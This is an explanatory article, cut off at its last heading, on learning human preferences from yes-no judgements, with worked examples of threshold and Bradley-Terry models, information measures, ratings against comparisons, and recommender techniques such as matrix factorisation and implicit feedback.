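# Learning human preferences from yes-no judgements, and what such models can and cannot generate

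## What is a yes-no judgement, and what is learned from it?

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that models what people like from their choices and verdicts. The data is often very coarse. Someone taps a heart under a chatbot's reply, gives a film a thumbs-down, or rejects a suggested sentence. Recommender systems use such signals to choose which existing film or product to show next. Developers of language models also use people's judgements to change what a model writes, which is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines RLHF as learning an objective from people's feedback instead of from a reward formula that an engineer wrote in advance.

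A yes-no judgement, or binary label, records whether one person approves of one whole output, but not why or how strongly. For example, a person might read twenty short poems written for the same request and mark seven yes and the rest no. The marks don't show the reasons for any choice, or whether the best of the seven was far better than the worst.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same judgement as a function that takes a conversation and a reply and returns 1 or 0. Its data came from heart reactions in Meta's chatbot. About one message in a thousand got a heart, and a message without one counted as a 0 whether the user disliked it or never thought about the button. The poem reader's answers are easier to interpret because the reader deliberately judged all twenty poems.

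### Two things called "binary"

Another way to ask is to show the reader two poems side by side and have them pick the better one. Lambert does this in *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different chatbot. He contrasts this with the question "Who is the president of the United States?", which has a right answer. The reader's pick is a comparison, but it also has only two possible values, and this is where the terminology goes wrong.

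Papers on preference learning use "binary" in different senses. In *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) and *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey of work on image generators, "binary feedback" means a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single output. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) it means a choice between two responses, and *REAL* (2024) uses "binary human preference data" in the same sense. Kaufmann and colleagues use both senses in a single table, which has one row for binary comparisons and another for binary critique, their term for a good-or-bad verdict on one piece of behaviour. Some pages later, they use "binary" to mean that the person judges two things at once rather than one.

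This matters to anyone who has a database of likes and reads that a method "works with binary feedback". If the method needs comparisons, the likes won't fit, because each one usually belongs to a different request and nobody saw two replies side by side. Comparisons can be converted into yes-no labels, but the labels may be wrong. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a training method for yes-no labels, splits each comparison in its data into two examples, with the winner marked desirable and the loser undesirable. But nobody had approved the winner, which may have been the less bad of two bad answers. Similarly, a reader might have happily accepted a poem that lost to a very good one.

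People can also give richer answers than either of these. A star rating shows their degree of approval. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, made some of their yes-no labels from ratings by counting a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down, so a 4 and a 1 got the same label. In a comparison, people can also say how much better one option is, or that the two are the same. In a written comment, they can give a reason or suggest a specific change ("drop the last line").

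Kaufmann and colleagues report that people find comparisons easier to give than ratings, and that comparisons suffer less from bias and inconsistency. Someone judging a single item has no fixed standard to judge it against.

### Quality and threshold

Why did seven poems get a yes, and not twelve? The simplest model has two ingredients. Each poem has a quality u, a number for how good this reader finds it, and the reader has a threshold t, the quality at which a yes and a no are equally likely. Then

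P(yes) = σ(u − t)

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). It turns any number into a probability: zero becomes 0.5, large positive numbers come out close to 1 and large negative ones close to 0. Say poem A has quality 1.5 and the reader's threshold is 0.5. The gap is 1, and σ(1) = 1/(1 + 0.37) = 0.73, so the reader approves the poem about 73 times in 100. The formula gives a chance and not a certainty because people are inconsistent, and the same reader might well turn the poem down on a tired afternoon. A stricter reader with a threshold of 2.5 would approve the same poem only 27 times in 100.

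Jung and colleagues use this form for thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, with δ in place of t. Their δ is a single number for the whole dataset, not any one person's standard. It is halfway between the average scores of the approved and rejected outputs.

For comparisons the standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = σ(u_A − u_B)

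If poem B has quality 0.3, the gap is 1.2, and A wins with probability σ(1.2) = 0.77.

Suppose a reader judges poems A and B by how far their values, u_A and u_B, exceed the reader's threshold t. The difference between the two margins is (u_A − t) − (u_B − t) = u_A − u_B. The threshold cancels, so a strict reader and a lenient one who differ only in their thresholds compare the poems in the same way.

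Yes-no answers lead to the same place if one looks only at the occasions when the reader approves exactly one of the two poems. For the lenient reader, a yes to A with a no to B has probability 0.73 × 0.55 = 0.40, and the reverse has probability 0.27 × 0.45 = 0.12. A's share of those occasions is 0.40/0.52, or 0.77, which is the Bradley-Terry figure. The strict reader's probabilities are 0.24 and 0.07, and A's share is again 0.77. (The arithmetic treats the two verdicts as independent once the qualities and the threshold are fixed.)

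A comparison removes both t and any information about whether the poems are good. Adding 10 to the quality of every poem leaves all the comparisons unchanged. A reader can rank twenty poems carefully and want none of them. Yes-no judgements do show whether the reader wants a poem, but they mix taste with strictness. A no may come from a weak poem or a strict reader, because the answer depends only on the gap between u and t.

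One can also read t as the quality of an imaginary borderline poem, so that each yes means the judged poem beat the borderline one. In practice the borderline shifts, which a fixed t cannot represent. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that absolute feedback generally depends on an implicit baseline, the behaviour the person has come to expect. If the first ten poems are dreadful, the eleventh may get a yes it would not have got at the start.

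Both formulas also assume that one number per poem is enough. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the family of models this assumption comes from, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). When β is zero, choices are random, and as β approaches infinity, the person always chooses the best option. Bradley-Terry is the case of two options with β set to 1. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people depart from the best choice in systematic ways, not just through noise (the framing of a question changes the answer, for instance), and that some values may not fit on a common scale.

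A reader might prefer A to B for its rhymes, B to C for its jokes and C to A for its ending. Giving A, B and C one score each cannot reproduce that circle. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists such circles among the known defects of preference data, along with preferences that change while people are still labelling. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) instead scores each pair, which allows circles. Bradley-Terry is the special case in which the pair's score is the difference between two single scores. One score per poem is probably a tolerable approximation for twenty poems on one theme, but it gets harder to defend as the outputs grow longer and more varied.

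### From twenty marks to a model

To score a poem that isn't among the twenty already scored, we need a function that takes in a text and returns its u. Developers train such a function, called a preference model, to predict people's judgements.

During training, the model gives each poem a probability of a yes. The training software then calculates a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the reader's actual answer. If the model put the chance of a yes at 0.73, the loss is 0.31 if the reader said yes and 1.31 if the reader said no. The software adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total loss. Comparisons work the same way, with the Bradley-Terry probability in place of the threshold one.

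Almost everyone starts from a model that has already been trained. Han and colleagues took a Llama language model with 8 billion parameters, which could already read before it was trained on any hearts, and replaced the layer that outputs words with one that scores the reply. Even so, many scoring functions fit twenty marks equally well, and the number of additional marks needed to choose among them depends on how much information each one provides.

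Developers call a preference model a reward model when they use its score as a target for training another model. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) prefer that name in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* because it describes what the model is for without implying that the model represents human values accurately.

### Judging, selecting, producing

A preference model judges a poem by estimating the probability that the reader will say yes to it. It can also select from a hundred poems by scoring each one and picking the highest. The reader's threshold, t, doesn't affect the ranking because the same t is subtracted from every score, but it does determine whether the top poem is worth showing to anyone.

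Neither task produces a new poem. That requires a generator, which is a model that creates new outputs, such as a language model or an image model.

A good judge of poems can't necessarily write good ones. Plenty of good critics can't write verse, and even a perfect ranking of a hundred dull poems puts a dull poem first. A model that judges ordinary poems well has been trained only on ordinary poems, while a generator in training may produce kinds of text that no reader has judged. Kaufmann and colleagues note that developers fit the scores to people's comparisons but then use them to train a system, and that this mismatch may leave the system worse than it could have been.

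The three are easy to confuse because one score can serve in all of them. Han and colleagues used their score to predict how users would react to candidate chatbots before release. In training, they also drew four replies at a time from the generator, kept the highest-scoring one, and updated the generator on it. Drawing n outputs and keeping the highest-scoring one is called best-of-n selection. It falls between selecting and producing because the generator writes the candidates and the preference model only chooses among them.

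### What the generator has before anyone marks a poem

The first stage of training a language model is pretraining. As Ethayarajh and colleagues describe it, developers take a large body of text and train the model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from everything before it. Nobody's approval plays any part in this stage. To predict well, the model has to learn spelling, grammar, rhyme, what a goldfish is and how poems about small animals tend to go. It learns bad verse along with good. The resulting model is best thought of as giving every possible text some probability of being the response to a given request, though most of these probabilities are tiny.

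Developers usually then train the model further on example requests with suitable responses. The twenty marks are used only after this training. The generator has already learned what a poem is, so the marks are needed only to shift its existing probabilities, which can be done with several training methods.

Developers keep a copy of the generator as it was before preference training. This is the reference model, and the distance between the trained generator and this copy has a standard measure, the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence. For each possible output, take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained generator and its probability under the reference model, then average over what the trained generator actually writes:

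KL = Σ p_trained × log(p_trained / p_reference)

The divergence is in nats if the logarithms are natural and in bits if they are base 2. Suppose half of the reference model's poems rhyme, and after training nine in ten of the generator's poems do, with nothing else changed. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37 nats, or about half a bit. If the generator instead always wrote one particular poem, which the reference model would write once in a thousand tries, the divergence would be ln 1000, or 6.9 nats.

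KL divergence measures how much the generator has changed, but not whether it has improved. A generator that came to avoid rhyme nine times in ten would also have a divergence of 0.37 nats. Developers track the divergence because, as Ethayarajh and colleagues explain, a generator trained only to maximize the reward model's score may stop writing grammatical text. To counter this, developers usually subtract from the score a penalty proportional to the divergence.

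### What is at issue

For someone with twenty poems marked yes or no, or twenty million likes, the first question is whether yes-no labels can help produce useful new outputs or only help choose among existing ones.

There is also a choice of model. A recommender-style scorer uses past yes-no signals to predict which existing items a person will approve, and ranks them. A generative model can write new items, or it can act as a generative judge, which assesses an item by writing a verdict, often with reasons. How do these approaches compare on the same people and items?

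The last question is what someone would have to measure to show that a system can write a poem this reader would mark yes, when people have only seen it recognise one.

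## How much does a yes-no answer reveal about what a person wants?

A yes-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and it usually carries less because people can often guess it in advance. If a reader approves nearly every poem, one more yes tells us very little. Entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is. For an answer that is a yes with probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

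A verdict's entropy is 1 bit when the reader has a 50% chance of approving the poem, about 0.29 bits when the chance is 95%, and about 0.08 bits when it is 99%. A hundred verdicts on poems with a 99% chance of approval therefore carry about 8 bits in total, as much as eight verdicts on poems with a 50% chance.

The entropy of the answers is only an upper bound on what they reveal about the poems. A reader who judged every poem by tossing a fair coin would produce one full bit of entropy per answer, but the answers would reveal nothing about the poems. Because entropy includes this randomness, we need another measure of how much the answers reveal about quality.

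### How many answers it takes to measure quality

Fisher information measures how much an answer narrows down an unknown number, here the poem's quality u. In the previous section's formula, the probability of a yes is p = σ(u − t), and we assume we know the threshold t. If u rises by a small amount, p rises by p(1 − p) times that amount, so the slope is p(1 − p). The variance of a single answer is also p(1 − p). Fisher information is the square of the slope divided by the variance, so it equals p(1 − p).

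Information from independent answers adds up, so after n answers the standard error of the estimate of u (roughly the size of error to expect) is about 1/√(n × p(1 − p)). Reducing it to 0.5 takes 4/(p(1 − p)) answers.

| Chance of a yes | Gap u − t | Entropy in bits | Fisher information | Answers for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 16 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 25 |
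| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.29 | 0.0475 | 84 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.08 | 0.0099 | 404 |

The gap in quality between the last two rows is 1.65, larger than the gap between the first two. But the approval rate rises by only 4 points from 0.95 to 0.99, compared with 30 points from 0.50 to 0.80. If a reader gives twenty verdicts on each poem, all twenty will be yeses 82% of the time for the 0.99 poem and 36% of the time for the 0.95 poem, so we can't confidently tell from twenty yeses which poem we have.

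At the bottom of the scale, a poem with a 1% chance of a yes also needs 404 answers, but few people need to know which of two very bad poems is worse. Differences among very good poems matter much more to anyone choosing a poem to show or training a generator to write better ones, and yes-no answers give the least information about those differences.

### Comparing the best with the best

If a reader compares two equally good poems, each with a 0.99 chance of a yes, each poem wins half the time, and each comparison carries the maximum 0.25 of Fisher information about the difference between them. Sixteen comparisons estimate that difference to a standard error of 0.5. Reaching the same precision with separate yes-no verdicts would take 808 per poem, or 1,616 in all. Even for two borderline poems, it would take 64 verdicts in all, though each comparison requires reading two poems.

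Comparisons also reveal little when one poem nearly always wins, because the result is as predictable as a yes to an excellent poem. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) derives limits on how accurately anyone can estimate quality from comparisons. Its upper bound on the error grows as the qualities spread further apart, because very small and very large probabilities are hard to estimate. So comparisons work best between poems of similar quality, which someone has to identify first.

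Yes-no ratings can help identify which items are worth comparing. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) built a model that learns from both ratings and comparisons by treating each rating as a comparison with a borderline item. They tested it on simulated people. In one simulation, there were 100 items, a few of them far better than the rest, and each comparison used as much of the budget as eight yes-no ratings. The simulation collected the ratings first and used them to steer the comparisons towards the best items. Fageot and colleagues measured how well the estimated scores correlated with the true ones, giving the top items the most weight.

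With a budget worth 100,000 ratings, ratings alone or comparisons alone gave a correlation of about 0.6, while a mixture gave over 0.9. Any mixture that gave each kind at least a tenth of the budget did about equally well. Using the whole budget for ratings gave about a thousand per item, which still wasn't enough to rank the top items correctly. Comparisons alone probably did badly because, without ratings to guide the choice, the pairs were random. Fageot and colleagues were looking for a setting in which mixing works better, so the size of the gain may not carry over to real users.

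Asking a harder question can also help. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) recommends wording prompts so that people's thresholds fall where most of the items are, for instance by asking whether an essay is better than good instead of better than average. If a stricter question raises the reader's threshold by 4, the 0.99 poem's gap shrinks from 4.6 to 0.6 and its chance of a yes drops to about 0.65. Measuring its quality to the same precision then takes fewer than 20 answers instead of 404.

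### Why inconsistent answers reveal more

A perfectly consistent reader would say yes whenever u is above the threshold t and no whenever it is below, and so would give the same poem the same answer every time. The twenty marks would sort the poems into two piles, and more answers could only show more precisely where the threshold lies.

An inconsistent reader's answers reveal more than a consistent reader's. A poem one unit above the reader's threshold gets a yes about 73 times in 100, and a poem two units above it about 88 times. With enough answers, the approval rates show which poem the reader likes more and by how much. Engineers use the same effect when they add noise to a signal before rounding it, so that averaging many rounded values recovers detail lost in each one.

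Nobody will judge the same poem a hundred times with a fresh mind, and Fageot and colleagues call even several independent ratings of one item by one user unrealistic. The repeated judgements have to come from other people or from the same person judging similar poems, which a preference model can pool.

Answers from other people add information because some people are stricter than others. In the model that Villemaud and colleagues study, all users rank the items in the same order and answer without noise, but each has a different, unknown threshold. The first user's answers split the items into two bins, and each later user whose threshold falls inside a bin splits that bin again. If the thresholds are spread evenly along the scale, the share of users who approve an item equals its score, so differences in strictness across a crowd can reveal scores, much as inconsistency does for one reader.

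Ranking items from yes-no answers takes many users. When users far outnumber items, and thresholds and scores follow the same distribution, the ranking error that could remain, summed over all items, is about 2n²/m places for n items and m users. With 50 items, it takes 2,500 users to reduce this to 2 places, the error contributed by one pair of neighbouring items whose order is unknown. Sorting 50 items by comparisons takes roughly n log₂ n answers, or about 280, and under the model's assumptions any user can give them. The yes-no method needs even more users if the thresholds cluster away from the items' scores.

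In theory, more response categories also help. A five-star scale gives each user four thresholds instead of one, which in this model cuts the number of users needed to a quarter, assuming people apply all four without noise. Villemaud and colleagues expect noise to make their ranking problem harder. One reader's judgements need some noise to show degrees of liking, but with many readers whose thresholds vary, extra noise mostly makes those degrees harder to estimate.

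We can use noise-free answers to order items by quality, but not to work out how far apart they are. If we stretch the top of the quality scale and move all the items and thresholds with it, every noise-free answer stays the same. The logistic formula yields distances only because it assumes a particular shape for the noise. If real readers' noise has a different shape, the estimated distances will be wrong even where the order is correct.

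### Scoring against comparing in experiments with people

The arithmetic so far is based on the assumption that people's answers are equally noisy however the question is asked. Shah and colleagues tested something close to this in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each experiment had 100 participants, who were randomly assigned either to give each item a number or to pick the higher item in each pair. The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items had the higher number, and counted the errors.

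| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
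| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparisons did better than scores every time. The results suggest that people don't compare two things by first scoring each one. If they did, scores should have done at least as well, since a set of scores already contains an order.

The tagline and search-result tasks are the closest to matters of taste. They have no correct answers, so "error" means how often participants disagreed with each other. Comparing items in pairs had a small advantage on these tasks (2 and 5 points). Some of the time saved may come from giving one answer per pair instead of one per item.

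Comparisons can produce fewer errors per answer and still give a worse final estimate, because each one carries less information than a score. Shah and colleagues tested this by repeatedly drawing five people from each group and estimating the true values from their answers. For city distances, the squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. For spelling mistakes, where the two formats were about equally noisy, scores did very slightly better, at 0.350 against 0.358. They advise collecting a few answers of each kind and measuring the noise before choosing a format.

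None of these participants gave yes-no answers. A yes or no is easier to give than a number between 0 and 100, but both require a standard to judge against, so the results probably apply in part to yes-no answers.

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared two ways of judging a language model's responses. Annotators rated single responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, chose between pairs of the same responses, with the option of answering "equal". The study then checked whether the higher-rated response was also the one chosen. The two methods gave different results in 58% of 500 comparisons by people, and in 59.4% of about 42,000 comparisons by the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo.

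Ratings and choices may be more closely related than the 58% suggests. A pair of responses that were both rated 5 counts as a conflict if the annotator preferred one when asked to choose. People also disagree when the format is the same. One annotator's choices matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, with half credit where just one side said "equal". The conflicts also fell mostly on responses that people saw as close in quality, where a small change in judgement can flip the result.

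Still, noise doesn't seem to explain all of the disagreement between ratings and side-by-side choices. Bansal and colleagues found cases in which annotators rated the denser response higher but chose the more accurate one when they saw the two together. The format of the question seems to change what people pay attention to. The ratings also bunched near the top of the scale, with about 80% of the responses scoring above 4 and a large share of them getting the maximum of 7. Ratings can't show which of two responses with a 7 a person prefers, and yes-no answers have the same limit for all responses above the reader's threshold.

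The format also affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices, then used each for best-of-n selection. When people judged the results by choosing, the system trained on choices beat the original generator by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the margins were 4 points for the system trained on choices and 5 for the one trained on ratings.

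More recent work tests the same question on AI judges. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) had two language models assess six candidate replies in each of 300 situations. The models' judgements correlated at 0.71 when they compared replies directly and at 0.36 when they scored each one separately. The paper estimates that reaching a reliability of 0.8 takes about 1.6 comparisons per reply, or seven separate scores. The comparisons also matched the majority of human rankings somewhat better (0.73 against 0.63 to 0.69), which matters because two models can agree and both be wrong. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) likewise reports that a scale built from comparisons by five AI judges agreed with human ratings 2.0 to 5.6 points more often than direct scoring did.

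The advantage isn't universal. *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?* (2026) describes a 2-billion-parameter model trained to choose among candidates. Scoring candidates one at a time stayed competitive across five benchmarks, although showing the model the whole set helped on some tool-selection and binary-decision tasks. Having access to the other candidates did not guarantee that the model compared them effectively.

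### Personality from likes

A few hundred yes-no answers can reveal a lot about a person, even though each one reveals little. The best-known demonstration is *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015), in which 86,220 volunteers completed a 100-item questionnaire about their own personality. A statistical model predicted the results from the volunteers' Facebook Likes, and Facebook friends judged the same people using a short questionnaire. The correlation with the self-ratings was 0.56 for the model's predictions and 0.49 for the friends' judgements.

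*New Stanford research finds computers are better judges of personality than friends* (Stanford News, 2015) reports that the model needed 10 Likes to judge someone's personality better than a work colleague could, 70 for a friend or roommate, 150 for a family member and 300 for a spouse. The average user had about 227 Likes.

Part of the explanation is that the volunteers chose a few hundred things to Like on Facebook from an enormous number, rather than judging each page in turn. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes an earlier study, by Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, that used a table of 55,000 possible Likes. If all of those were equally popular, knowing that someone had picked a particular one would give log₂ 55,000, or nearly 16, bits of information. A reader who says yes or no to twenty poems chosen by somebody else gives at most one bit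 per poem.

Interpreting the Likes also required outside data. *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being* explains that Youyou and colleagues used LASSO regression, a form of linear prediction that gives most of its inputs no weight. They used data from people who had both liked pages and filled in the questionnaire to learn which Likes go with extraversion, for example. There is no comparable data for interpreting twenty marks on poems from a single reader.

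The comparison with a spouse makes the model sound more accurate than it is. A correlation of 0.56, when squared, means the predictions account for about 31% of the variation in the self-ratings. *Toward Psychoinformatics* reports lower correlations in the earlier study, between 0.29 and 0.43 for the five main personality traits. The model also had an advantage over the friends, because it learned from thousands of completed questionnaires how people rate themselves, which was what it had to predict.

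People's written words predict at least one thing about them, their income, better than their Likes do. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* found that predictions from Likes correlated with actual income at 0.27, and predictions from status updates at 0.41. Using both raised the correlation only to 0.43, so the Likes added little. None of these studies measured what a person wants from a new piece of writing. Knowing that a reader is extraverted might help a little in choosing a poem for them, but it isn't enough to predict which joke about a goldfish they will find funny.

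### What a yes leaves out

Suppose all seven approved poems are short and rhyme, and all the rejected ones are long and don't. The reader might love rhyme, or might only have time for short poems, and the twenty marks fit both explanations equally well. More marks will help only if some of the new poems have one of these features without the other. A yes also doesn't show which part of a poem the reader liked. The reader may approve a twelve-line poem for its last line, but the mark applies to the whole poem. Asking separately about the rhymes and the ending would reveal more about what the reader likes.

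In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) tried to work out the reasons for people's choices afterwards. Their data comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbot replies, so it contains no yes-no judgements despite the paper's title. After removing ties, non-English conversations and conversations longer than one exchange, they had 18,319 comparisons.

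Vodrahalli and colleagues showed the language model GPT-4o each comparison of replies, told it which reply the person had chosen and asked for likely reasons. GPT-4o produced 4,469 different labels, then merged them into 230 categories. The researchers kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of the data. Clarity came up in 48% of the comparisons, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29% and conciseness in 15%.

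More than 89% of GPT-4o's labels fall into these 21 categories. The figure appears in the abstract as the share of variation in preferences across individuals that the categories capture, but it doesn't measure how people differ from one another. Nobody asked the original users why they chose as they did.

Fifty human raters each saw 20 of the comparisons and picked likely reasons from a list that mixed GPT-4o's suggestion with reasons taken from elsewhere in the data. They picked GPT-4o's suggestion more than 70% of the time and "other reason(s)" about 8% of the time. The suggested reasons are therefore believable, but the raters, like GPT-4o, were guessing about strangers, so their agreement doesn't confirm the actual reasons. GPT-4o could also compare the chosen reply with a rejected one, which isn't possible with a single thumbs-up.

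Yes-no answers also don't reveal whether one person's yes means the same as another's. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) considers reviewers who each score a different paper on scales that may be distorted in any way, so a higher score from one reviewer needn't mean a better paper. Yes-no answers have the same problem when a lenient reader judges one poem and a strict reader judges another. Having both readers judge both poems helps, because the same two thresholds then apply to each poem.

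How much each person cares is harder to measure. Suppose ten readers judge two poems, A and B. Six like both and slightly prefer A, while the other four love B and can't stand A. If the readers compare the poems, A wins six to four. If they answer yes or no to each poem, B gets ten approvals and A gets six, which seems a better summary of what this group wants. But the yes-no result is better only because the four readers dislike A enough to say no. If they found A just about acceptable, both poems would get ten approvals, and neither format would show how strongly the four prefer B.

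Recent theory describes this kind of loss precisely for comparisons. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues that an algorithm given only which option people prefer cannot always pick the model they like most overall, because it has no information about how strong the preferences are. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) notes that even modest information about strength can reduce the loss exponentially, but leaves open how to collect information that reflects what people value. Asking for a number may not work, since people often don't know how to rate the quality of an answer numerically. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* instead asks them how much they would be willing to pay.

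## What can a recommender learn from clicks and likes?

Twenty yes-no judgements from one person can be explained in many ways. A recommender-style scorer narrows down the explanations by using the judgements of everyone else who rated the same items. If hundreds of people who agree with a viewer about nineteen films also like a twentieth, the viewer will probably like it too, and predicting this doesn't require knowing why.

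Engineers call this collaborative filtering. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) contrasts it with content filtering, which describes each item directly. For example, in the Music Genome Project, which the radio service Pandora uses, a trained analyst scores every song on hundreds of musical characteristics. Collaborative filtering needs no analyst because it infers each item's description from the pattern of clicks and likes.

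### Filling in one cell

Suppose four people have marked four films, with 1 for a yes and −1 for a no. Dev hasn't marked the weepie.

| | Farce | Weepie | Car chase | Slow documentary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Ben | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Carla | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Dev | −1 | ? | −1 | 1 |

Matrix factorisation gives every person and every film a short list of numbers, called factors. To predict a mark, it multiplies the person's factors by the film's, position by position, and adds the results. With two factors each, these values reproduce all fifteen known marks:

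| Person | Factors | Film | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (1, 1) | Farce | (1, 0) |
| Ben | (1, −1) | Weepie | (−1, 0) |
| Carla | (−1, 1) | Car chase | (0, 1) |
| Dev | (−1, −1) | Slow documentary | (0, −1) |

For Ben and the car chase, the sum is 1 × 0 + (−1) × 1 = −1, which matches the table. For Dev and the weepie, it is (−1) × (−1) + (−1) × 0 = 1, so the model predicts a yes.

The first factor seems to run from sad to funny and the second from slow to fast, but the software had no such labels. Other factors would fit equally well (we could swap the two positions, for instance), but any two-factor solution that exactly reproduces the fifteen marks predicts the same yes for Dev. Some factors have no meaning anyone can name, but in Netflix's data, Koren and colleagues found lowbrow comedies and horror at one end of the first factor and serious films with strong female leads at the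 other.

The software starts with guesses for the factors and corrects them one mark at a time. Say Dev's factors start at (0.2, −0.1) and the farce's are (1, 0). The prediction is 0.2 and the real mark is −1, so the error is −1.2. The software adds a tenth of the error times the film's factors to Dev's, so his first factor falls from 0.2 to 0.08. His second doesn't change because the farce's second factor is 0. The film's factors are corrected in the same way. Real systems may use 20 to 100 factors, which is enough to fit a viewer's few marks perfectly and still predict new ones badly. To reduce this problem, developers add a penalty for large factors.

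Koren and colleagues handle a user's strictness separately from the factors. In their example, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than average, and a critical user called Joe gives 0.3 less than most people. Joe's estimated rating for *Titanic* is therefore 3.9 stars before the factors adjust it. Joe's 0.3 corresponds to the threshold t in the earlier formula.

This makes twenty marks much more informative, because other people's marks have already fixed the films' factors and the twenty only have to place one viewer among them. But a film that nobody has marked has no factors, so a pure collaborative filter can't predict whether someone will like it. Engineers call this the cold start problem, and it applies to every newly generated poem. The preference models that developers use to train generators take the text itself as input, which makes them more like the Music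 Genome Project.

### A missing click is not a no

Most people rate very little, but services can record what they watch, buy and click. Engineers call these records implicit feedback. Hu, Koren and Volinsky, in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, used them to build a recommender for television shows and found that they contain no reliable evidence of dislike. Someone who never watched a show may dislike it, may never have heard of it or may have been out when it aired. Watching or buying something isn't reliable evidence of liking it either, since people buy gifts and fall asleep in front of the television.

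Leaving out the missing entries doesn't help. Only yeses would remain, and a model that predicted a yes for everything would fit them perfectly.

Hu and colleagues turn each record into a guess about preference and a weight for how much to trust it. The guess is 1 if the person watched any of the show and 0 otherwise. The weight is 1 + 40r, where r is the number of times the person watched the show, with a partial viewing counted as a fraction. A show watched twice has a weight of 81, one watched 70% of the way through has 29, and one never watched has 1. An error on the twice-watched show counts 81 times as much as an equal error on the unwatched one. Not watching a show still counts as weak evidence of a no, but the habits of similar viewers can outweigh it.

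The weight doesn't measure liking. People may watch a favourite film once and a fairly good series every week.

### Comparisons made from clicks

*BPR* (Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues, 2012; first appeared in 2009) points out a problem with training a model to predict 1 for clicked items and 0 for the rest. The items it will later have to recommend are all among the zeros. A model flexible enough to fit its training data perfectly would score them all 0 and couldn't rank them. Models trained this way work only because developers stop them from fitting the data too closely.

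Their alternative, Bayesian Personalized Ranking, trains on pairs. It takes a user u, an item i that the user clicked and an item j that the user didn't, and assumes that the user prefers i:

P(u prefers i to j) = σ(x_ui − x_uj)

Here x_ui is the user's score for item i, which can come from matrix factorisation. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, although the user never compared the two items. The training software draws such triples at random and pushes the two scores apart. If the scores are 1.5 and 0.3, the model gives the assumed order a probability of 0.77, and the push is proportional to the remaining 0.23, so pairs that the model already orders well have little effect. Two unclicked items never form a pair, so training never requires the model to score them the same.

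Rendle and colleagues report that their personalized rankings scored higher than any single ranking shared by all users could. So clicks carry information about individual taste as well as popularity.

Like yes-no judgements, the method is weak at distinguishing among the best items. It never pairs two clicked items, so a user's own clicks don't directly show which one they like more. As with any comparison, the scores also don't show whether the user wants any of the items, so someone who would rather watch nothing still gets a ranked list.

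### Retrieval, then ranking

Large services can't run a detailed model on everything they hold. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* estimates that users of Twitter, now X, write roughly 400 million posts a day and that each user reads a few hundred of them, or about one in a million.

Recommenders usually work in two stages. A fast model retrieves candidates, and a slower, more accurate one ranks them. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes one neural network for each stage. According to *From Models to Systems* (2024), the first stage typically cuts millions of items to hundreds. The feed code that xAI (2026) released for X in May also retrieves posts and then ranks them. The ranking stage can't recover items that the first stage wrongly dropped, because it never receives them.

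### What the catalogue contributes

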